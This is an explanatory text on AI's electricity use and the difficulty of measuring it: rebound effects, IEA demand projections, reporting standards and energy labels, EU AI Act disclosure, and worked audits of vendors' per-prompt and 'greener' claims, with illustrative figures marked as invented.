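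Saving electricity on each AI task may cause little rebound in use, because electricity is a small part of the cost. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, $45,000 is $9,000 a year. One kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost $876 at ten cents each, or about 9% of the combined annual cost. A lower clock speed that saves a fifth of the electricity without reducing the chip's output therefore makes an answer less than 2% cheaper, which gives customers little reason to ask for more answers. Serving software that gets twice as many answers from each chip nearly halves the cost of an answer, so it could cause a much larger rebound.

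People can also spend the money or time they save on something else. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, give the examples of drivers who spend the money saved by an efficient car on air travel, and owners of robot vacuum cleaners who may spend the time saved on shopping or travelling. The operator of a single service can't measure these indirect effects, but can measure how much more people use the service itself.

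### Why a higher total doesn't prove a rebound

Suppose the energy per task falls tenfold in a year while the number of tasks rises fifteenfold. Total energy is then 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 times what it was. The efficiency gain may not have caused this rise, because use might have grown anyway after advertising, better answers or a new feature. Judging the gain's effect requires comparing the total with what it would have been without the gain, which nobody can observe.

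The table starts from a service that used 100 megawatt-hours in the first year and 150 in the second, and tries four assumptions.

| Growth in use without the efficiency gain | Total without the gain | Total with the gain, if use had not responded | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 MWh | 10 MWh | 156% |
| 1.5-fold | 150 MWh | 15 MWh | 100% |
| 5-fold | 500 MWh | 50 MWh | 22% |
| 12-fold | 1,200 MWh | 120 MWh | 3% |

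The efficiency gain raised the service's total electricity consumption only if use would have grown less than 1.5-fold without it. If use would have grown 12-fold anyway, the service would have needed eight times as much electricity without the gain.

Much of the published evidence for a rebound in AI doesn't establish whether efficiency gains caused the growth in demand. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. Demand therefore grew faster than efficiency, but it might have grown as much without the efficiency gains. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing economists who think the Jevons paradox oversimplifies the links between efficiency, growth and behaviour.

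A company can get a better estimate from its own customers by lowering the price or raising the usage limit for a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two groups. If a software change has halved the energy per answer and the customers with the lower price ask 30% more questions than the others, the rebound is 30%. The test doesn't count people who sign up because of the lower price, or products that become worth building only once answers are cheap, so the true rebound is probably higher.

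### How much electricity data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030.

| | 2025 | Growth during 2025 | Projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 17% | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh | about 50% | 465 TWh |

The figure of 150 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centres is calculated from the IEA's statement that their use will slightly more than triple to 465. It implies that they accounted for roughly 50 of the 70 terawatt-hours that data centres added in 2025. Global electricity demand grew by 3% that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. "AI-focused" means that a building has many accelerators, so the category excludes AI that runs on ordinary servers elsewhere.

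The IEA bases its projection on how many servers manufacturers are likely to ship, not on how many questions people will ask. In its central case, yearly shipments of accelerators rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Better software can therefore lower the projected total only if it leads companies to buy fewer chips or run them less. The projected 950 terawatt-hours already allow for substantial efficiency gains, so subtracting them from the total would count them twice. The IEA also says that efficiency is increasing the use of AI, and names the Jevons paradox, but it doesn't estimate the size of that effect in its projection.

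The projection also depends on people using AI for much heavier work than short questions. The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, comparable to all the world's internet searches, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, even at a high estimate of one watt-hour each. At that rate, every person on Earth would have to ask about a hundred more questions a day to use the extra 315 terawatt-hours expected at AI-focused centres by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, concludes that the investment and the projected electricity use imply "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". Kauf infers this from what companies are building. None of the companies that publish energy per query has said how it will divide its new capacity between training, video, agents and other uses.

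The IEA's 2025 scenarios, in *Energy demand from AI*, include one with the same demand for AI as the central case but stronger progress on efficiency. In that scenario, data centres would use 970 terawatt-hours in 2035, more than 15% less than in the central case. Slower adoption and construction delays would hold the total at about 700 terawatt-hours, while faster adoption would take it above 1,700. Adoption and construction therefore change the total far more than the extra efficiency does, though every scenario already includes the efficiency gains that the IEA considers likely.

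### A fixed task and the newest model

Two findings from 2026 seem to contradict each other. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Sustainable AI Group, which estimates the energy use of closed models with its CLEER method, found in September that a frontier model's release date has "no meaningful relationship with energy".

The tenfold fall the IEA describes is for a task that stays the same. The IEA cites research in which the computation needed for a given level of language performance halved roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Leading AI chips have also improved their performance per watt by 30–40% a year. Using operations as a rough guide to energy, these together give nearly a fourfold improvement, so the rest of the fall has to come from things like fuller batches, lower precision and less idle time. Those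 savings can't continue at the same rate for long because, for example, a full batch has no room for more requests.

Machines that aren't shared by many users seem to have improved more slowly. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested models small enough to run on a personal computer on a fixed set of real queries. Accuracy divided by power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. This measure doesn't reflect faster answers at the same power, so it may understate the fall in energy per answer.

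CLEER's dashboard holds the number of tokens fixed, not the quality of the answer. If a developer uses a more efficient design to build a larger and more capable model, the energy per token can stay the same while the answers improve. Suppose a company is choosing a model for a task that last year's best model did well:

| Model | Energy per token | Tokens per task | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
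| Last year's best model | 2 J | 500 | 1,000 J |
| This year's small model, equally good | 0.2 J | 500 | 100 J |
| This year's best model | 2 J | 500 | 1,000 J |
| This year's best model, with long reasoning | 2 J | 5,000 | 10,000 J |

Both findings are true of these invented figures. The energy needed for last year's task has fallen tenfold, and the best model uses as much energy per token as its predecessor did. The company uses 90% less energy if it keeps its standard and moves to the small model. If it always takes the newest model, it saves nothing, and with long reasoning it uses ten times as much energy as before.

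CLEER may also miss some progress because its estimates reflect how models run now. An old model running on new chips and serving software benefits from both, so comparing models by release date would leave out most of the improvement in hardware and serving. The mixture of large and small models, or errors in the estimates, could also hide a trend. CLEER's result is therefore compatible with the IEA's claim, but it doesn't confirm that energy per task is falling tenfold a year.

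The difference between a fixed task and a changing one also affects the world totals. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 1.5-fold in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold and the tasks stayed the same, the centres must have done fifteen times as many. But the major providers reported only three times as many active users, so each user would have needed to set five times as many tasks. More likely, much of the extra electricity went into heavier tasks and training. Multiplying the IEA's "energy per AI task" by the number of users therefore can't predict the total.

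### Whether efficiency can contain the total

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues forecast that the carbon footprint of machine learning training would "plateau, then shrink" as models, chips and data centres improved. Later company reports, collected by Luccioni and colleagues, show company emissions rising instead. Google's 2024 report showed emissions 48% higher than in 2019, an increase the company attributed mainly to data centres' energy use. Microsoft's emissions were 29% higher than in 2020, and Baidu's were 33% higher than in 2021. The IEA finds that the combined electricity use of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grew by another 20% in 2024, to 110 terawatt-hours.

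These figures don't strictly refute the forecast, because it concerned training, while company totals also cover inference, construction and services unrelated to AI. No company publishes a yearly total for training alone. But a plateau in training wouldn't be enough to limit AI's total footprint, because most of AI's energy use has shifted to inference, according to the IEA. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that Google has said adding AI to its products may make emissions harder to cut, even though the company reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median prompt.

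The optimists have better support from the past. Koomey and Masanet argued in 2021 that similar predictions of soaring electricity use during the dot-com boom failed because the data were poor and the forecasters missed large gains in data centre efficiency. The IEA says that in the early 2010s efficiency offset most of the growth in computing. Even Luccioni and colleagues agree that efficiency alone was largely sufficient in the past.

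The past may be a poor guide, though, because the largest operators have already made some of the easiest savings. Moving from a building with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 saves a quarter of the electricity, but a building that has already reached 1.1 can save at most another 9% this way. Improvements in chips are also gradually slowing, according to the IEA. Efficiency didn't hold the total steady in 2025, but it still could if demand grew slowly, as in the scenario that levels off at 700 terawatt-hours.

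### Limits and prices

Luccioni and colleagues conclude that efficiency won't be enough while companies profit from growth, because they will reinvest the savings in larger models and new products. *Expert Assessment* (2025) agrees and calls the rebound effect one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment, citing Wright and colleagues (2025) among others. Their evidence from outside computing includes road improvements that led to more congestion, and higher crop yields that made farming profitable on more land. In AI, the evidence is mostly that efficiency and total use have risen together, which can't distinguish a rebound from growth that would have happened anyway.

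The case for limits doesn't depend on settling that question, because a total that is too high has to come down whatever made it rise. Efficiency programmes don't limit total use, and neither do most voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* describes a coalition of governments and 37 AI companies formed at a summit in Paris. Its members promised to develop standards for measuring energy use and to share research on efficient AI, but a company could do both while its electricity use doubled.

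A tax can restrain use if it adds back the cost that efficiency removed. If the price of an answer falls from 1 cent to 0.5 and a tax adds 0.5, customers have no new reason to ask for more, and all of the energy saving remains. Luccioni and colleagues cite research showing that such policies have controlled some rebound effects. But a tax on electricity or carbon would have to be very high to do this for AI. If electricity is 9% of the cost of an answer, doubling the price of electricity raises that cost by 9%, which a modest improvement in software would cancel. Such a tax would affect which power stations and chips a company uses more than how many questions its customers ask.

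A tax on tokens would affect use more directly. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes one to address unemployment and inequality, not energy use, and accepts that it might slow the growth in demand. It suggests waiting until AI produces transformative economic growth, so the tax would not restrain the present expansion. A flat tax per token would also tax a small model's token at the same rate as one that takes ten times the energy. A cap on total electricity or emissions avoids both problems and works even if nobody knows how customers respond to prices, but a regulator has to set the level and decide who gets to use the allowance.

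Masley objects in *Jevons' Paradox* that people too readily treat greater use as bad. If cheaper answers let a million more people get help they need, the total rises, but so does the benefit. This is a good reason not to treat a high rebound as proof that an efficiency gain was a mistake. But the extra electricity still causes emissions, so someone has to judge whether the additional use is worth them. Luccioni and colleagues suggest judging each use separately, for instance by favouring applications that serve development goals over personalised advertising.

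### Supply limits and savings elsewhere

For the next few years, the supply of equipment may limit AI's electricity use more than efficiency or policy does. The IEA reports that manufacturers can make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. New transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten in many places. Local opposition also helped block or delay 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Because of such obstacles, the IEA left its projection for 2030 almost unchanged, even though large technology companies planned to raise their investment by about 75% in 2026.

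When chips are scarce, with every chip busy and customers waiting, software that halves the energy per answer lets the same chips give twice as many answers. The chips still draw about the same power, so the rebound is close to 100%. Lowering a chip's clock speed does reduce total energy use if it cuts power without slowing the chip's work, unless the site is also short of electricity and the operator uses the spare power to run more chips.

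But shortages are an unreliable way to protect the climate. The IEA expects them to ease and says growth could speed up after 2030. Meanwhile, the wait for grid connections has led American developers to plan their own gas-fired power stations. A shortage can therefore reduce the number of data centres while raising the emissions per kilowatt-hour of those that companies build.

Another view is that the savings AI could bring elsewhere, such as the 13 exajoules a year the IEA estimates, matter more than the electricity it uses. Luccioni and colleagues cite one measured saving, from a Google study in which navigating with Google Maps cut users' emissions by an average of 3.4%.

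The same abilities can raise emissions. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that AI makes oil and gas cheaper to extract, which can increase demand and slow the move away from fossil fuels. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day. Some Microsoft employees estimated that the resulting emissions could be more than six times what the company aimed to remove from the air that year, but Microsoft's carbon accounts did not include them. A fair estimate of savings elsewhere has to count such increases as well as the reductions. It also has to subtract the energy used by any economic growth that AI causes, though the IEA expects energy use to rise proportionally less than economic output because much of the growth would be in office work and other services that use little energy.

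### Setting a budget for the total

A team can't control the world's demand for AI, but it can decide how much energy its own service may use. A target for energy per task shows whether the engineering is improving, and a budget for the total shows whether the footprint is falling. The two are linked:

**allowed energy per task = total budget ÷ expected number of tasks**

If use doubles, the energy per task has to halve to keep the total the same. Suppose a team has a budget of 110 megawatt-hours a quarter and a target of 1.5 watt-hours per answer by the third quarter.

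| Quarter | Answers | Energy per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 million | 2.0 Wh | 100 MWh |
| Second | 70 million | 1.5 Wh | 105 MWh |
| Third | 110 million | 1.2 Wh | 132 MWh |

By the third quarter the team has beaten its target for energy per answer by a fifth, but it has still exceeded its total energy budget by a fifth. To stay within the budget with 110 million answers, it needed to get down to 1.0 watt-hour per answer. If the team had forecast the growth in answers at the start of the year, it could have set that as the target, or decided then that the growth was worth a larger budget.

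A budget can also mislead on its own. The total may fall because customers have left, even though each remaining answer uses more energy than before. It may also seem to fall because the team has moved work to another company's model, so the budget should include estimates for purchased services. It should also cover training, failed runs and idle machines. If the service replaces an older system, the team can subtract the electricity that system used, but only after the older system is switched off.

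It also helps to record energy per task both for a fixed set of test tasks and for real customer requests. The test tasks have a minimum quality standard, and the team reruns them whenever it changes the model. If the test tasks use half as much energy as last year but the average customer request uses twice as much, the efficiency work has succeeded and requests now need more computation, perhaps because someone switched on reasoning by default. The team can then review that default instead of searching for a software fault.

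SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, calls efficiency gains "necessary but not sufficient" on its blog. It recommends an internal carbon price that shows each department the environmental cost of its computing. At $100 a tonne and the US average of 384 grams per kilowatt-hour, the third quarter's 132 megawatt-hours would cost about $5,100, or less than a hundredth of a cent per answer. Such a small charge makes the use visible but is unlikely to change what a department does. A budget has more effect because somebody has to approve going over it.

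A company should ideally decide what to do with an energy saving before making it. If new serving software cuts a job's energy use by 72%, the company can switch off the machines it no longer needs, or return them if they are rented. If it leaves them running, other work will probably fill them, and doing 3.6 times as much of the same job would use up the whole saving. The company may have good reasons to do that work, but it should report the change as extra output rather than as a cut in its footprint.

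## Reporting a footprint and checking someone else's claim

Outsiders can tell whether a company has reduced its footprint or produced more output only if it reports the amount of work alongside the energy used. They also need to know what else affects the figure, such as what it covers and the electricity supply. A usable report lets readers redo the arithmetic and, if they have similar equipment, repeat the measurement.

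### What a usable report contains

| What to state | What a reader can't check without it |
|---|---|
| The task, the amount of work and the quality reached | Whether a saving came from doing less work, or doing it worse |
| The type and number of chips, and the hours they ran | Whether the average power is physically possible |
| Versions of the model, library and driver | Whether a later release has already changed the result |
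| Settings such as batch size, precision and power cap | Whether a comparison was fair |
| The boundary | Whether two figures cover the same things |
| The instrument or estimation method | How large the error could be, and in which direction |
| Energy in kilowatt-hours, before any carbon figure | Whether the software or the electricity supply made the difference |
| Carbon intensity, with its date and type (average or marginal, location-based or market-based) | Whether the conversion is right, and how to update it |
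| The number of runs, including trials and failures | How much computation the result really took |
| The spread between runs, and a range for assumed values | Whether a difference could be chance |

All this can fit in a paragraph. For the earlier job with eight GPUs, with invented details filled in, it might read:

> Eight H100 GPUs trained the model for 250 hours, using PyTorch 2.9, 16-bit numbers and a batch size of 64. The model reached 82% accuracy on a public set of medical questions. NVML power readings, taken once a second, add up to 1,000 kWh. Multiplying by assumed factors of 1.74 for the rest of the server and 1.2 for the building gives 2,088 kWh. At 332 g/kWh (Texas, 2025 average, location-based), the run emitted 693 kg of CO2 equivalent, excluding manufacturing. Eleven trial runs used another 1,400 kWh at the chips. Three short repeats differed by up to 3%.

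A reader can work out that each chip drew 500 watts on average, which is plausible for a 700-watt chip. Adding the trial runs and multiplying again gives a footprint of about 5,000 kilowatt-hours for the whole project.

Raza and colleagues propose a shorter list for openly released models. It adds water use and the base models each model came from. It omits the quality reached, so it is better for adding up footprints than for comparing methods.

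### Standards and labels

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* explains how to calculate a program's emissions per unit of work. The foundation is an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft. Its specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in March 2024. The formula is:

**score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ units of work**

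Suppose a service reserves a server for an hour and uses 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity to answer 10,000 requests. At 400 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, the electricity accounts for 800 grams. If manufacturing the server emitted 1,000 kilograms and the server lasts four years, that hour's share is about 28 grams. The score is 828 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.083 grams per request.

Anyone who reports a score must also disclose its boundary and method. The energy figure should include all reserved hardware, even when it is idle. Offsets and clean-power contracts can't lower the score.

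The standard also lets reporters choose between measurements and models, and between average and marginal carbon intensity. On the earlier example grid, with an average intensity of 180 grams and a marginal intensity of 450, one program could have two scores that differ by a factor of up to 2.5, and both would conform. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has to verify a score. A score is also a rate, so it can improve while total emissions rise.

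The Green Software Foundation ratified an extension, SCI for AI, in late 2025. Its *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes separate scores for the provider, who develops and trains the model, and the consumer, who runs it. For language models, the consumer's score is measured per token. This is a weak basis for comparing models, because two models can have the same score even if one writes 5,000 tokens where the other writes 500 and so uses ten times the energy. For agents, the unit is a complete workflow, which avoids the problem. The foundation planned to submit the extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*. Until ISO adopts it, only the parent standard has international status.

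AI Energy Score gives models one to five stars for the GPU energy they use on a fixed task, measured on Nvidia H100 chips. Accuracy doesn't affect the stars. The project plans to recalculate them about every six months, so a model can lose a star without changing, and a rating means little without its date. For text generation, the project compares each model only with others in its size class, so a five-star model in the largest class can use more energy than a one-star model in the smallest.

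MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware and software, has an optional power measurement that reports figures such as energy per inference alongside the speed results. Participants with poor energy figures have a reason to leave them out, so the published energy results may not represent the market.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) lists guidelines from the International Telecommunication Union, L.1801, as published. As of February 2026, its tentative calendar showed an IEEE standard, P7100, and a European one, prEN 18287, as due later that year. A report that claims to follow "the standard" should therefore give that standard's number and version.

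### How people react to an energy label

A label saves energy only if people act on it. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 British participants to choose between two fictional chatbots and then use the one they picked. One chatbot had five stars for performance and the other had three. A control group of 192 people saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw energy grades like those on European household appliances, with an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one.

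In the control group, 4.7% chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3% of those who saw the energy grades, roughly an eightfold increase. The paper's figure of "more than 12" refers to the increase in the odds, meaning the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't. If this B-rated chatbot used a tenth as much energy as the F-rated one, the shift would cut average energy per answer by about a third, even though most people still chose the F-rated one.

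Both chatbots were the same model, GPT-4o mini. Yet among the people who saw energy grades, those who chose the B-rated chatbot were less satisfied than those who chose the other one. Their median satisfaction score was 5.33 against 6.00, and they rated the chatbot's quality at 5.00 against 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect worse answers perceive them as worse. But the participants chose their own chatbot, so those who picked the B-rated one may have been stricter judges. Assigning the chatbots at random could separate the two explanations.

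The researchers also looked for moral licensing, in which people who have made a virtuous choice feel entitled to use more. Both groups wrote similar numbers of prompts, of similar length. This is weak evidence against moral licensing, because the test had so little statistical power that it could easily have missed a real difference.

The task was short and had low stakes, and Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in real use. An earlier tool, GPTFootprint, displayed resource use inside ChatGPT. *Scout* (Shahid and Imteaj, 2026) reports that it raised awareness but had limited success in reducing use. Picking a different chatbot is probably easier than asking fewer questions. Klesel and Messer suggest making the efficient model the default, or routing questions automatically, so people don't have to choose each time.

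### What the EU AI Act requires

These standards and labels are voluntary, but the EU AI Act legally requires makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and makers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Green Software Foundation. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 left the requirement unchanged.

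The documents go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to customers or the public. It is also unclear how much they must cover. Llopis-Garcia reads the duty as mainly about training, because it directly follows the entry on training computation, but concedes that the wording has no such limit. The form in the accompanying code of practice has entries for training energy and, where applicable, inference energy. A company can claim an exemption if its chip or computing supplier hasn't given it critical information.

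The Act requires energy figures but not carbon figures. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes its own carbon standard, lists this as a gap but admits that energy is easier to verify and to compare between countries. Energy is the better figure to require first, since anyone can convert it to carbon later. The Act's more serious weakness is that it prescribes no method, so even the regulators may receive figures they can't compare. The European Commission's progress report on standards isn't due until August 2028.

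### How many developers disclose anything

The public still depends on voluntary disclosure. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that 84% of the use went to models with no environmental disclosure.

Raza and colleagues list ten well-known models released between 2020 and 2024. Developers had reported training emissions for four of them, three of which came from Meta. The researchers estimated emissions for another five and gave no figure for the last. They selected the models themselves, so four in ten is not a disclosure rate for the industry.

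Less information is available about running the models. In late 2026, Llopis-Garcia found no major provider that published inference energy per token, though Google and Mistral had published figures per prompt or answer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers emissions reports, but as of October 2026 none of these reports broke down AI use by model.

### Reasons for withholding data

One reason for withholding data is confidentiality, since the energy per token, combined with the price, could help a rival estimate a model's size and profit margin. AI Energy Score tries to protect such secrets by allowing closed models to be tested in a secure, self-contained software environment, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. The project publishes only aggregate results, and whoever uploads the logs has to attest to them. Outsiders must rely on that attestation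 because they can't rerun the test.

A company needn't wait for a standard before publishing a figure, though companies also point to the lack of an agreed method. When the foundation ratified SCI for AI, Jonathan Turnbull, who leads work on the environment and AI at Google, said that "we first need a consistent way to measure it". A common method would make figures easier to compare, but Google had already published its figure for Gemini with a stated boundary.

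The Coalition for Sustainable AI says that AI's share of energy use is hard to isolate because most AI runs in buildings and on chips that also do other work. It recommends dividing up the shared energy and documenting the assumptions, instead of leaving that energy out. If a supplier has the missing data, the buyer can ask for them in the contract. AI Energy Score offers a sample clause that treats a failure to disclose energy data as a possible breach.

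### Accounting for AI bought as a service

For a company that buys AI, the emissions belong in scope 3 (the supply chain). EU rules require companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to report every significant scope 3 category, if climate change is material to them. From 2027, revised standards also include purchased cloud and data-centre services as a separate item, where applicable. Llopis-Garcia says companies currently either leave AI out or multiply what they spent by an emissions average for the whole computing sector.

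Llopis-Garcia, of the Barcelona company SOMA AI, first published a four-tier alternative in June 2026. The buyer picks a tier for each AI service according to the data available.

| Tier | What the buyer knows | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The supplier's carbon figure for this customer | Use the figure as supplied |
| 2a | Exact token counts for each model | Weighted tokens × a factor for the model class and region |
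| 2b | The number of messages or users | Estimate the tokens, then proceed as in 2a |
| 1 | Only the amount spent | Spending, adjusted for inflation × a sector average |

Tier 3 is empty for now because no major provider offers customers independently assured figures for their own AI use. In tier 2a, a new input token counts as 0.30 of an output token and a cached input token as 0.05. The factors cover the server, idle machines, cooling, manufacturing, construction and a share of the final training runs. If a model's size is secret, the method estimates its class from the supplier's price tiers. A model that can't be identified goes into the class with the highest emissions.

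Suppose a company pays €300 for 100 million tokens from a mid-sized model in an unknown region. At the method's default of 0.039 kilograms per million tokens, the estimated emissions are 3.9 kilograms. The sector average of 0.118 kilograms per euro gives 35 kilograms before adjusting for inflation, nine times as much. If the supplier doubled its price, the second estimate would double too, even though the computation would be the same.

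Llopis-Garcia claims to deliver "a traceable figure", which means an auditor can follow the steps behind it, and says that nobody has tested its accuracy against metered energy. The figure may well be too low, because published per-query estimates that could describe a mid-sized model are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high as the method's. The customers' figures also may not add up to the provider's total.

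How much this matters depends on the buyer. In one worked example, a firm with 200 people emits 8.5 kilograms a year through its AI use. On Masley's numbers, that is about a fifth of what an average American emits in a day, so even a sevenfold error would hardly matter. In another example, fifty developers using coding agents emit 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model or 8.3 tonnes with a frontier model, so the team has good reason to collect exact token counts and test whether the smaller model is good enough.

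### Auditing "0.2 Wh per prompt"

Suppose a company announces, "Our assistant uses 0.2 Wh per prompt," and adds that this is 17% less than Google's 0.24.

**What does the figure include?** This question comes first because the answer could reverse the claim. If the figure covers only the accelerators, it should be compared with Google's 0.14 watt-hours for accelerators alone, and the assistant uses 43% more. Suppose the company says the figure covers the whole service, including idle machines and cooling.

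**Which prompts does the figure cover?** The company says 0.2 watt-hours is the average for ordinary text prompts with answers of about 300 tokens. That average excludes reasoning prompts, which make up a tenth of the traffic and use 13 times as much energy each. The average over all prompts is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.44 watt-hours. The claim can still be true of ordinary prompts, but multiplying 0.2 by all the traffic would miss more than half of the energy.

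**Is the claim consistent with the servers' power and speed?** A prompt that takes 0.2 watt-hours uses 720 joules, or 2.4 joules for each of 300 tokens. To match that, a 12-kilowatt server must generate 5,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example. The company's logs show that speed at the busiest hour. Over a whole day, servers handling only ordinary prompts average 9 kilowatts and 2,000 tokens a second, which is 4.5 joules per token or 0.375 watt-hours per prompt. The company measured its busiest hour, so the claim is false for the service as a whole. If the daily logs had shown 2.4 joules per token, the claim would have passed this check.

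**When did the company measure it, and who checked?** An old figure may describe a model that the assistant no longer uses. An outside check would make the logs more credible, but a figure from the best hour still wouldn't be a daily average. The company's clean-power contracts don't matter here, because the claim is about energy.

If the company refuses to answer, 0.2 watt-hours is still plausible for a short response from a busy service. That figure is good enough for a rough screening calculation, but not for ranking the assistant against Google's.

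### Auditing "60% greener"

Suppose a software company says its new library is "60% greener" and, when asked, explains that emissions from a standard training job fell from 500 grams to 200. The auditor asks for the energy and carbon intensity behind both figures, then reruns the old library under the same conditions as the new one.

| Test | Energy | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
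| Old library, company's test | 1.25 kWh | 400 g/kWh | 500 g |
| New library, company's test | 1.00 kWh | 200 g/kWh | 200 g |
| Old library, with the new test's grid and batch size | 1.05 kWh | 200 g/kWh | 210 g |

In the first two rows, the claim falls from 60% to 20% because the company ran the second test on a cleaner grid. The Green Software Foundation's specification doesn't allow such a comparison. It requires the baseline to use the same method and assumptions as the new score, and to leave out only the change being tested.

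The third row reduces the 20% energy saving to about 5%, because most of it came from a larger batch size that the old library could also use. But if the new library chooses the larger batch automatically, people who never change the defaults will save the full 20%.

Next, the auditor checks whether both versions reached the same accuracy. If the new one stopped at 90% and the old one at 92%, the new library's energy figure covers less work. If the new version needs 10% more training to reach 92%, it uses 1.10 kilowatt-hours, more than the old one, so the claim fails.

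If the accuracy is equal, the saving of 0.05 kilowatt-hours could still be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.04 kilowatt-hours, three runs of each version leave the saving uncertain, but ten runs of each make it credible. The company could then say that its library uses about 5% less energy on this training job, with the same hardware, settings and accuracy.
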